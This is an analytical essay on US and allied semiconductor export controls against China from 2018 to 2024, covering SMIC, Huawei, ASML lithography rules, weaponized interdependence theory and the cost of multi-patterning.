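SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in April 2018, according to a Nikkei report cited in Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The Dutch government at first granted an export licence. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reported in January 2020 that the US had campaigned to reverse this decision. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Prime Minister Mark Rutte. The campaign began in late 2018, and the officials shared the report during Rutte's visit to Washington in July 2019, according to Evertiq's *Dutch cancel ASML chip-equipment sale to China*. The Dutch government did not renew the licence.

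SMIC could keep using its DUV machines, so its work did not stall as Jinhua's had. The lack of EUV machines hurt SMIC later, when it tried to make finer chips. In November 2025 McGuire testified that China still could not make chips of the 5 nm generation or beyond without EUV. The weakness of this approach for Washington was that it depended on Dutch consent. The Dutch foreign ministry said it had sovereign discretion over such licences.

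### Huawei and its foreign chipmakers

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. It let some transactions continue under a temporary general licence, which it extended and then withdrew in August 2020 (Thompson Hine, 2020). But the listing applied only to goods subject to US export controls, and most chips made abroad fell outside it. Huawei designed many of its own processors and had TSMC, the leading contract chipmaker, make them in Taiwan.

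BIS closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it issued a rule, *Export Administration Regulations* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2020), that adapted the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American technology or tools. Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed. On August 17 BIS extended the rule to those chips and added 38 Huawei affiliates to the 115 Huawei entities already on the list, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Expands the Huawei Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

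TSMC's plants use American tools, so TSMC now needed a US licence to make chips for Huawei in Taiwan. The US government stopped TSMC's sales to Huawei by changing its own regulations, whereas it had lobbied for months to stop the export of one Dutch machine.

### SMIC and the 10-nanometre line

SMIC was Huawei's most obvious replacement for TSMC. On December 18, 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List, in a batch of 77 organisations and individuals. Its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian companies and the armed forces share technology, and evidence of dealings between SMIC and Chinese military suppliers. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) expected the listing to hurt Huawei too, because SMIC supplied it with many components.

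SMIC's terms were much milder than Jinhua's. BIS applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, including EUV technology, and promised to judge all other items case by case. For 60 of the other names in the batch, it presumed denial for all items. A Commerce official told reporters that SMIC was mainly making older chips and would certainly need an American tool to reach 10 nm. The official called the policy a "forward-looking technology redline" (Export Compliance Daily, 2020). Like the old sliding scale, it let SMIC buy equipment for older chips, but the line would not advance with the industry.

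Multi-patterning lets a plant make 7 nm chips on machines it also uses for 28 nm ones, so few tools clearly met the "uniquely required" test apart from EUV machines, which the Dutch were already withholding. The official was right that SMIC needed American tools, but BIS could still license most of them, and SMIC later made 7 nm chips without EUV.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, offer a theory of the power that Washington was using. They argue that many global networks become lopsided, as a few nodes, such as banks or computers, become hubs that the others can hardly avoid. This happens because newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, and well-connected nodes also learn more from their contacts. Companies build these networks because they are efficient, but governments can then use them for coercion. Earlier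 scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had expected globalisation to make countries depend on each other, so that coercion would usually hurt both sides.

One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries the messages banks use to arrange payments. It connected about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016, and as more banks joined, it became harder for any bank to leave.

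A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also cut opponents off from the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, a state needs physical or legal authority over the hub, and the laws and agencies to use that authority. If the hubs are spread over several countries, those countries may have to cooperate. The United States and its allies could monitor payments through SWIFT and exclude banks from it. On the internet, the United States could collect vast amounts of data but had no legal means to make its companies cut other countries off. The oil market has many suppliers and no single hub to control.

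Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips imperfectly. Banks need SWIFT because other banks use it, but chipmakers need ASML or Lam Research because hardly any other companies can build the machines. That is closer to ordinary dependence on a scarce supplier, which Farrell and Newman treat as a separate source of power. Still, the conditions in their theory explain much of what happened. The US government had authority over three of the five leading toolmakers and an agency ready to use it, and Jinhua's plant stalled within weeks. Washington had no such authority over the EUV machine, so it had to persuade the Dutch government.

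Huawei's case complicates the theory because the United States gained authority over TSMC by rewriting a rule. A state's reach over a hub depends partly on how far it will stretch its own law and on whether other countries accept that. The theory also explains when a government can use a chokepoint better than when it will. BIS, for example, could have denied SMIC far more than it did.

The panopticon effect was much weaker because a chip order need not name the chip's final user, whereas a payment message names both parties. In 2024 a chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, turned out to match one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Beijing company not then on the Entity List, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo only after the discovery. Taiwan News reported that Sophgo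 denied doing business with Huawei. Cutting a company off can even reduce what outsiders know about it. Once the foreign engineers had left Jinhua, they could no longer see what the plant was doing.

Farrell and Newman acknowledge that using a chokepoint also gives its targets a reason to develop alternatives. They point to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. Dai recalls that the United States cut ZTE off from American suppliers earlier in 2018, crippling it for three months until a settlement in July. Farrell and Newman argue that the ban made China's government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

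Huawei reacted on a much larger scale. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said in 2023 that Huawei had begun making chips in 2022 with an estimated $30 billion in government support. Huawei had bought at least two plants and was building three more, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. In Fox Business's *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*, a BIS spokesperson said it was "no surprise" that companies under such severe restrictions had sought state help to develop their own technology.

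But China had set its goals for chip self-sufficiency well before any of these cases, so the restrictions can explain only the added urgency and money. Farrell and Newman also expect dependence to last for some time, since members leave a network only when the disadvantages of staying outweigh the benefits. Chinese toolmakers had just 14% of their home market in 2023, by McGuire's figures. A chokepoint can be useful for years and still weaken, at a speed that depends on how hard the product is to copy.

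### Why listing single companies was not enough

Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury need specific facts about a company and a majority vote to list it. Meanwhile, its sister companies can keep buying. McGuire argues that company listings alone cannot keep up. BIS listed PXW, a Shenzhen chipmaker, because of the risk that it would pass goods to another listed company. In an October 2024 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that two of PXW's sister companies, SwaySure and Pengxinxu, posed the same risk. Earlier that year, the South China Morning Post reported in *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network* that officials were still deciding whether to list SwaySure, CXMT and several plants with links to Huawei.

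Restricting a company in stages also gives it time to stock up. Jinhua had little warning and ran short of materials within months. Huawei had a year between its listing and the first rule on foreign-made chips, and another three months before the second. During that time it could order foreign-made chips that BIS would later block.

A listed company could also keep buying whatever BIS agreed to license, as SMIC did with chipmaking tools. McGuire believes the listing still left SMIC less advanced than it would have been with unrestricted access to equipment. He also says the Biden administration saw the effect of these early restrictions and concluded that it should widen them.

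BIS still restricts single companies. In 2026 it ordered American toolmakers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments* noted that Hua Hong might be able to replace the American machines with ones from China or other countries.

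## 2022: country-wide controls and the security case

In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from targeting individual Chinese chip companies to country-wide controls. BIS restricted supplies to every plant in China that made chips beyond certain technical thresholds, whether or not anyone had linked the plant to the Chinese military. Officials defended the rule as a military precaution, but they also wanted to slow China's progress in AI and preserve a lead in chipmaking. The case for the controls differs for each of these aims.

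### "As large of a lead as possible"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the new policy three weeks before the rule was issued. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), a speech at a technology conference on September 16, he said the earlier sliding scale had required the United States to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". It now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said.

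The sliding scale had given officials a rough target for the size of the US lead. Seeking the largest possible lead removes that target, so any sale that helps China advance works against the policy, however far behind China already is.

Sullivan also cited the restrictions that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year. He said these had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, so export controls could harm an adversary and even weaken its forces over time. The example can also be used to argue against restricting advanced chips, because weapons that work with dishwasher chips do not need them.

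BIS adopted Sullivan's goal. Kendler (2022) told exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the United States must "seek to maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, and that the new rule was meant to achieve this.

Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official whose law firm represented many of the affected companies, called the speech "transformational" in an interview, *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* (Schneider and Zhang, 2022). He said that since the Cold War, governments had mostly controlled goods with an identifiable link to weapons. Sullivan wanted to control some goods for their strategic value, as the United States had once done against the Soviet bloc.

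### The rule of October 7

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out to limit China's ability both to buy high-end chips and to make them, according to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The controls on manufacturing began with a three-part definition of an advanced chip.

| Type of chip | Threshold | What the threshold measures |
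|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm generation or below, or any non-planar transistor | Non-planar transistors rise above the silicon surface, which gives better control of the current |
| DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern |
| NAND flash | 128 layers or more | NAND flash stores data without power, and makers add capacity by stacking layers of memory cells |

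An exporter needs a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction, even a spare pump, to a Chinese plant that it knows makes such chips. This rule is much stricter than the "uniquely required" test that BIS had applied to SMIC, because it depends on what the plant makes rather than what the machine is for.

Sellers who do not know what a plant makes still need a licence for chipmaking tools, materials, software and know-how on the Commerce Control List, but not for ordinary goods. Kendler added that sellers should check suspicious orders, such as one from a plant that says it makes older chips but wants a machine specially designed for advanced ones.

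BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned plants and promised to judge applications for American and allied companies' plants in China case by case. TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix soon received one-year licences, according to *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Kendler also said the control covered only plants that make chips at the restricted level, not those that carry out later steps without changing that level. This seems to have left out packaging, and perhaps the stacking of finished DRAM dies into HBM, which BIS did not yet control.

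BIS also listed eleven kinds of thin-film deposition machine that need a licence for any plant in China, whatever the plant makes. One kind deposits a metal that helps set the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Most of the others form the contacts and wiring that connect transistors, usually from cobalt, tungsten or copper. In an advanced chip, the holes for these contacts are so narrow that the metal can close over at the top and leave a gap inside, which raises the electrical resistance. One entry covers machines that can fill a hole less than 40 nm wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide, without leaving a gap, at less than 500°C.

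Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, explained the choice at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank (CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). Only American companies made these machines, he said, so China could not buy them elsewhere, as it had after the Emcore and ETEC cases. He acknowledged that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop their own versions in time. BIS added no lithography machines to the list, although lithography is China's weakest point.

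The rule's broadest provision concerns China's own toolmakers. Exporters need a licence for anything they know will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. Estevez said the purpose was to stop China from copying the tools it could no longer buy. But the provision also covers less advanced equipment, including lithography machines that print features just under 2.5 microns, when Chinese plants were already printing smaller features in the 1990s. Kendler described the rule as narrowly scoped, which is fair for the eleven machines but not for this provision.

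BIS expected only about 50 extra licence applications a year for the listed machines and 25 under the controls on chip and tool manufacturing, against 1,600 for AI chips and related goods. These numbers are small for an attempt to hold back a whole industry, probably in part because, as Estevez said, companies do not waste time applying for licences they know BIS will refuse.

BIS put the manufacturing controls into effect the day it announced them and took public comments afterwards, citing the urgency of the threat. Wolf suspected that BIS also wanted to prevent stockpiling, which Huawei had had plenty of time to do.

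### American engineers leave Chinese plants

The licence requirement for US persons who support advanced chip production in China took effect on October 12. Under the older rules on weapons programmes, US persons had generally needed a licence only when they knew that their work would contribute to a weapon. BIS now argued that they often could not know, because China had blurred the line between civilian and military production. It therefore notified all US persons that helping an advanced plant could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The link to such weapons is remote for an engineer who calibrates a machine for making phone memory, but the requirement gave BIS some control over equipment that its other rules did not cover.

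The effect was immediate. CSIS reported that ASML had told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rule, and that foreign toolmakers were withdrawing support staff from Chinese plants. At least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip companies were US citizens, and they had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship or residence status. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, reports that many American executives, engineers and scientists resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of NAND flash, asked core American staff to leave.

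Estevez did not know how many people had left. He said he had not been "trying to go after the billing clerk", only people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, and he promised clearer guidance. Fujian Jinhua had lost its foreign engineers in much the same way in 2018, but this time many companies were affected at once. The American Journal of International Law article also reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment were down 40% in November. One month's trade figures can swing for many reasons, so the departures are better evidence of the rule's first effects.

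### The official argument

BIS argued that the Chinese military wanted AI and supercomputers, which need advanced chips. Those chips need special tools, and the tools need skilled people to run them. Because of military-civil fusion, BIS argued, foreign sellers could not keep their products out of weapons by choosing their customers carefully. Wolf pointed out that this went far beyond traditional controls, which covered items such as chips hardened against radiation. BIS was now restricting goods several steps earlier in the supply chain.

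The claim about military-civil fusion is the best supported part of the case. GAO's study twenty years earlier had shown how easily a weapons programme could use a commercial plant, and how rarely US officials inspected one. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, by Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, concludes that under such conditions the only realistic way to prevent military use is to end all sales. Allen was writing about AI chips, but chipmaking machines are no easier to track. This shows that a narrower control would fail to prevent some military use, but not that preventing it is worth the loss of civilian trade.

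As evidence on weapons design, BIS cited two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American processors and which BIS believed were helping with nuclear explosive work. BIS also cited a US intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Faster computers let designers model more explosions and missile flights in the same time. But BIS had described the two machines in February 2015, so the work was already under way with chips that were more than seven years old when the new rule appeared. BIS did not estimate how much the newest chips would improve Chinese weapons.

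The human rights argument has a similar weakness. BIS wanted to limit the use of AI to track Chinese citizens, and the 28 organisations on which it tightened existing restrictions included SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, all known for facial recognition. But Estevez said that China was "already using" AI to suppress its own population. It was doing so with chips it already had, and those surveillance systems would keep working without better chips. The restrictions could make new systems more expensive or less capable.

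AI mattered most to the argument because it has so many military uses. BIS listed decision-making, planning, logistics, autonomous weapons, electronic warfare, radar and signals interception, and Kendler added disinformation campaigns. She cited a US commission on AI, which had concluded in 2021 that a machine able to perceive, evaluate and act faster than a human gives an advantage in any field, civilian or military. If that is right, officials need not show that a particular chip will go into a particular weapon. It also becomes hard to say where the controls should stop, because any company that improves China's AI would add to its military potential. When an exporter asked Kendler what definition of AI the rule used, she replied that BIS relied on the technical parameters of chips instead.

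The security argument is weaker for the NAND flash threshold than for the thresholds on advanced logic chips and DRAM, which AI systems depend on. BIS pointed to the greater storage capacity of advanced memory, but a 96-layer chip can store as much data as a 128-layer one if it takes up more room. YMTC was also a promising commercial rival to foreign memory makers, and Apple had been planning to buy from it until American politicians objected.

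### Three different aims

A rule that keeps chips from a military may do little to slow AI research, and vice versa. Much of the debate about the 2022 controls conflates these two aims with each other and with a third, keeping the lead in chipmaking for its own sake.

Estevez insisted that the aim was military, saying that BIS's actions were "purely about national security" and denying that anyone was trying to destroy China's economy. But a military usually needs relatively few advanced chips and can pay a high price for them. A plant where most chips come out defective may still supply a missile programme, and so may smugglers or an old stockpile. Restrictions on tools would have to stop production almost completely to deny the military its most important chips. They are more likely to raise the military's costs and limit the number of systems it can equip.

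Restrictions on manufacturing work better against frontier AI than against weapons programmes. AI developers need very large numbers of affordable chips, so low yields hurt them much more. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* accordingly describes the 2022 controls as an attempt to degrade China's AI capabilities over time rather than to stop its immediate progress. But the developers are mostly civilian companies, so BIS has to justify restricting them by what their work may later do for the military.

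Another aim was to maintain the American industrial lead. Sullivan spoke of keeping a lead in chips themselves, and in the same speech promoted the CHIPS and Science Act, which Congress had just passed with $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. According to CSIS, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the controls "our defensive strategy" and said they would "prevent China from getting to the next step". The restrictions on Chinese toolmakers, including makers of old types of equipment, fit this aim better than the military one.

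Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive. This doesn't rule out an industrial aim, because Congress had declared in 2018 that national security requires a lead in technology and manufacturing. An official could therefore pursue an industrial lead and truthfully describe the purpose as national security.

The aims can also conflict. American toolmakers fund research partly from Chinese sales, so a control that slows Chinese AI may weaken the companies that are supposed to keep the United States ahead. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, later described the Biden policy's objective, the largest possible lead, as "clearly articulated". Though clear, the objective gave officials no way to decide how much an extra year of lead was worth, or which aim should give way when two conflicted.

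BIS set fixed thresholds for both AI chips and chip manufacturing. When Paul Scharre of CNAS asked Estevez whether the limit on AI chips would rise as the industry advanced, Estevez answered that BIS expected to keep "standing on that floor". If the manufacturing thresholds also stay where they are, the gap between China and the leaders can grow every year, as Sullivan wanted. But chips that count as advanced today will also become ordinary parts of cars and appliances, and the controls will then burden civilians more without gaining military value. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* suggests regular updates to the thresholds as one of several ways to narrow the controls.

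### Critics and defenders

Critics doubted that the Chinese military had much use for the newest chips. CSIS noted that many weapons rely on older chips, which China makes in large quantities and the rule hardly affects. Wolf, who generally approved of the rule, said that the overwhelming majority of uses for the items it covered were commercial. The United States already barred exports to China of anything designed or modified for military use.

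Defenders of the controls replied that the danger lay in the future. Fortune (2023) reported that the US government was most concerned about chips for weapons not yet invented. Estevez mentioned better sensors, guidance systems and radar evasion as well as AI. Counting the chips in today's missiles can neither support nor refute such a forecast. The defenders have a stronger case on AI, which needs advanced chips in bulk, than on missiles, which have worked well without them.

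At the CNAS event, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether BIS had considered proportionality, since the rule might harm China's economy more than its military. Estevez said this could be a consideration but national security would override it. He argued that the rule affected only the most advanced part of the industry, and that China could go on making chips for airbags and washing machines. Earlier in the discussion he had said that BIS does "not balance trade with national security". The Export Control Reform Act requires BIS to consider fully the economic impact of controls, but only on the American economy, so the law does not require BIS to weigh the harm to China's. Bateman's question is still a fair one for anyone who accepts only the military aim, but someone who also wants to slow China's AI companies will count part of the civilian damage as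 a success.

Bateman also asked whether the controls would drive China to build its own industry. Estevez said that he would not discount Chinese ingenuity, and that BIS had restricted components for Chinese toolmakers partly to slow that effort. After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) argued in *The Tech High Ground* that China's leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before the United States considered such controls.

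Others warned that the rule would confirm Chinese fears of containment. Kevin Klyman, a technology policy researcher, told Fortune the United States had launched a "surgical strike" on China's chip industry. *Running Target*, an analysis of Sullivan's speech by the consultancy Rhodium Group, argued that a more coherent strategy was emerging but that it risked "more extreme" regulation. Sullivan responded with the image of a small yard with a high fence, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) explains as cutting off only advanced technology with military relevance and leaving other trade alone. Estevez said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Wolf agreed that the rule was not "a broad decoupling agenda".

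The yard was small compared with the whole of US-China trade. Inside it, though, the administration wanted to stop China from advancing at all, and "containment" is a reasonable word for that one industry. Estevez's remarks did little to dispel the impression. He said that his review of China policy would end "when the Chinese change their behavior". When Brendan Bordelon of Politico asked what change would lead BIS to lift the controls, Estevez listed, among other things, an end to threats against China's neighbours, theft of intellectual property, human rights violations and economic coercion. He then added that changing China's behaviour was not his job. A Chinese official would find in these remarks no specific concession that could end the restrictions.

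The Chinese government rejected the security argument. It called the controls "sci-tech hegemony" and "technological bullying", according to the American Journal of International Law article. President Xi Jinping told Biden in Bali on November 14 that starting a technology war and cutting supply chains went against market principles and undermined international trade rules. A month later China opened a case at the World Trade Organization, claiming that the rule broke US commitments on trade in goods and services, investment and intellectual property. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls. The American argument about AI is broad enough to give this complaint some force, but it became so broad partly because of China's own policy of merging civilian and military technology.

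Some Americans objected that the United States had acted before its allies agreed to similar controls. US officials acknowledged that the American controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join. A Lawfare article defending the decision argued that the administration had got the scope, scale and timing right despite some flaws. CSIS reported that supporters feared longer negotiations would have given China time to divide the allies. Estevez called the rule a "down payment", which showed the Dutch and Japanese governments that American companies would bear some of the cost before Washington asked theirs to do the same.

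## 2023 to mid-2024: allied controls and China's 7-nanometre chips

The Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of their chipmaking tools, though neither copied the American rules. Their restrictions took effect in stages between July 2023 and January 2024, and Chinese plants used the time to buy machines. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a 7 nm chip, well beyond the limits BIS had tried to impose. SMIC had made the chip without EUV.

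### What the allies agreed to

The United States wanted two things from its allies. The first was a promise not to replace the American tools that China could no longer buy. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace these tools on its own, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Before the controls, Dutch and Japanese companies had little reason to develop such machines, because the research would cost billions of dollars and American companies would keep most of the sales. With the American tools barred from China, a newcomer could have had that market to itself and used the profits to compete elsewhere.

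The second was lithography, which BIS had left off its list in 2022. Dutch and Japanese companies made more than 99% of the machines that print patterns on wafers.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an agreement in Washington in late January 2023 but did not announce it (Swanson, 2023, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*). Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding". They probably hoped secrecy would make Chinese retaliation less likely.

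The Dutch trade minister explained her government's reasons to parliament in March, in a letter filed under *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She would have preferred a control through the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Russia was a member and could block it. The Netherlands would therefore make its own list, as EU law allows for reasons of public security. Like the American controls, the Dutch ones had both military and industrial aims. The minister said they were meant to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid unwanted strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership.

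The resulting regulation, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), took effect on September 1. Its most important entry covers ASML's more advanced DUV immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. The regulation also covers the membranes that protect EUV masks from dust, three kinds of machine for growing or depositing thin films, and specially designed parts for everything on the list. The ministry expected only 24 licence applications at first and 20 a year after that. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) described the policy as "country-neutral".

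Japan's rules took effect on July 23 and covered more kinds of equipment. The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists 23 items: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* notes that the rules name no target. In practice, however, exporters can use a general licence for friendly countries but need a stricter one for China.

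The larger differences were that the allies mostly had no equivalent of the Entity List, the foreign direct product rule or the restrictions on US persons, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. They could control unlisted goods only for military uses or weapons of mass destruction. A Japanese etching machine not on Japan's control list could therefore go to an advanced Chinese plant without a Japanese licence, while an American company needed a US licence to send the same plant a spare pump. Japan also did not control re-exports from other countries or the work of Japanese engineers living abroad, according to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*.

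These gaps could matter a great deal. When Japan restricted sales of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese suppliers legally moved some production to subsidiaries and joint ventures in South Korea.

### The chip in Huawei's phone

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on August 29, 2023, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. The research firm TechInsights examined the phone's main processor, the Kirin 9000s, and found features that pointed to SMIC as the manufacturer, according to CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip*. The phone brought Huawei back into the 5G smartphone market, which the 2020 rules had almost closed to it.

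The news should have been less surprising than it was. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* notes that SMIC was already selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022. TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC had been working on the improved process it used for Huawei since at least early 2020, long before the country-wide controls.

SMIC also had most of the machines it needed. It was already making 14 nm chips in 2019, and industry sources told CSIS that a plant moving between these generations can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment. Exporters pointed this out in their licence applications, and between November 2020 and April 2021 BIS approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

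Raimondo told Congress in September that there was "no evidence" that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". But an industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process about 35,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm combined, and used a third of that capacity for 7 nm. At 550 phone chips per wafer and a yield of about 50%, SMIC would make about 38 million working 7 nm chips a year. Huawei hoped to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with 7 nm chips. The yield is uncertain, however, and the Hudson Institute's *Mate 60 Pro Proves American Export Bans Are Working* cites estimates as low as 15%, which would reduce SMIC's output to under 12 million.

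### How repeated printing works, and what it costs

Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government retakes export control over ASML's fab tools* gives the resolution of ASML's older immersion machines as 38 nm. In one pass, such a machine can print 38 nm lines with 38 nm gaps, a pattern that repeats every 76 nm. Suppose a layer needs 20 nm lines and 20 nm gaps, which repeat every 40 nm. The plant first prints every second line, so the pattern repeats every 80 nm, which the machine can manage. An etching machine cuts these lines into a film on the wafer and trims them to the right width. The plant then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines and etches again.

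The second set of lines has to land almost exactly in the middle of the gaps in the first. If it is 2.4 nm off, the new gaps will alternate between 17.6 and 22.4 nm instead of all being 20 nm. Engineers call this error overlay. A machine with poor overlay can still print the lines, but more of the chips will fail.

Extra passes also take up machine time:

wafers per month = wafers per hour × working hours / passes per wafer

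ASML rates several of its immersion machines at 275 wafers an hour. The other numbers in this example are illustrative: a machine works 500 hours a month, each chip has ten fine layers, and each pass ruins 2% of the chips.

| | One pass per layer | Three passes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per wafer | 10 | 30 |
| Wafers per machine per month | 13,750 | about 4,600 |
| Yield | 0.98¹⁰ = 82% | 0.98³⁰ = 55% |
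| Good chips per machine | 100% | 22% |

Tripling the passes cuts the output of good chips by almost four-fifths. The plant can make up for this by buying more machines, including etching and deposition machines, if someone will pay for them. Experience also improves yield. TSMC reached a 76% yield on early 7 nm production in 2017 without EUV, so SMIC's lower yield was probably partly due to inexperience.

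Defects lower the yield of AI chips more than that of phone chips because AI chips are larger. *All In*, a Rhodium Group analysis (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), compares an Apple phone processor of 98 square millimetres with Nvidia's A100 AI chip, which measures 826 square millimetres. TSMC made both at 7 nm without EUV. About 600 of the Apple dies fit on a wafer, but only 66 of Nvidia's. If 20 defects each ruin a different die, the yield is 97% for the phone chip and 70% for the AI chip.

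At SMIC's yields the gap would be much wider. If defects fall at random and each one ruins a chip, a process that yields 50% on the Apple die would yield about 0.3% on the A100. Real yields are higher because defects cluster and designers can switch off faulty parts of a large chip. CSIS suggested that SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year if it used 35,000 wafers a month for them. With 66 dies on a wafer, that would require a yield of about 36%, which seems optimistic for a company that was losing half its phone chips.

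### The October 2023 equipment rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its equipment controls on October 17, seven weeks after the phone went on sale. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) moved the eleven deposition tools controlled in 2022 into older entries on the control list, partly because BIS expected other countries to adopt the same controls. It added more machines for deposition, etching, heat treatment and cleaning, along with equipment for EUV masks. It also extended the controls to other countries under US arms embargoes, to make it harder for China to buy through them.

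BIS also reversed part of its 2015 decision on dry etching machines by restoring a control on much more precise ones. It said only members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which does not include China, could supply these machines.

For lithography, BIS adopted the same measure as the Dutch: overlay, which is how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it has already printed. The Dutch regulation also has a test for feature size, but every machine in the table below meets it, so only overlay distinguishes the models. With the k of 0.25 that the regulation prescribes, an immersion machine's feature size is about 36 nm, against a limit of 45 nm. The Dutch restricted machines with an overlay of 1.5 nm or less, while BIS set its limit at 2.4 nm. Goujon and Kleinhans list the ASML models affected.

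| Machine | Released | Overlay, at most | US rule, October 2023 | Dutch rule, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1965Ci | 2013 | 2.5 nm | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| NXT:1970Ci | 2013 | 2.0 nm | Controlled for advanced plants | Not controlled |
| NXT:1980Di | 2015 | 1.6 nm | Controlled for advanced plants | Not controlled |
| NXT:2000i | 2018 | 1.4 nm | Controlled | Controlled |
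| NXT:2050i | 2020 | 1.0 nm | Controlled | Controlled |
| NXT:2100i | 2022 | 0.9 nm | Controlled | Controlled |

BIS cut to zero the share of American content needed to bring ASML's NXT:1970Ci and NXT:1980Di under US controls when the machines were going to an advanced plant. ASML's lasers come from Cymer, a company it owns in San Diego, so the US could now claim authority over the whole machine. BIS offered an exemption to any country that put the same machines on its own control list, so the Dutch could either control them or leave that to the US.

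The rule had a smaller effect than the table suggests. After talks with the US government, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule affected the older machines only at "a limited number of advanced production facilities". SMIC could still order an NXT:1980i for a plant that made 28 nm chips.

The Dutch government took over licensing of the two older models in September 2024. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), it gave security as the reason and promised to judge applications case by case. ASML (2024) called the change a "technical change" that would not affect its finances, since the company would apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one.

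BIS also relaxed one control. It exempted US persons working for companies headquartered in the United States or closely allied countries from most of the restrictions on helping advanced Chinese plants.

### Buying before the deadline

Chinese companies had plenty of warning. The Dutch government announced its planned rule in March 2023, brought it into force in September, and let companies deliver already licensed machines until January 1, 2024. Almost fifteen months passed between the first American country-wide rule and the last of these deliveries.

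China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs figures cited by CSIS. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan. ASML earned almost half of its net sales in China in the third quarter of 2023, as Fan (2024) reported in *ASML Says Blocked Export Permit to Affect Few Chinese Clients*.

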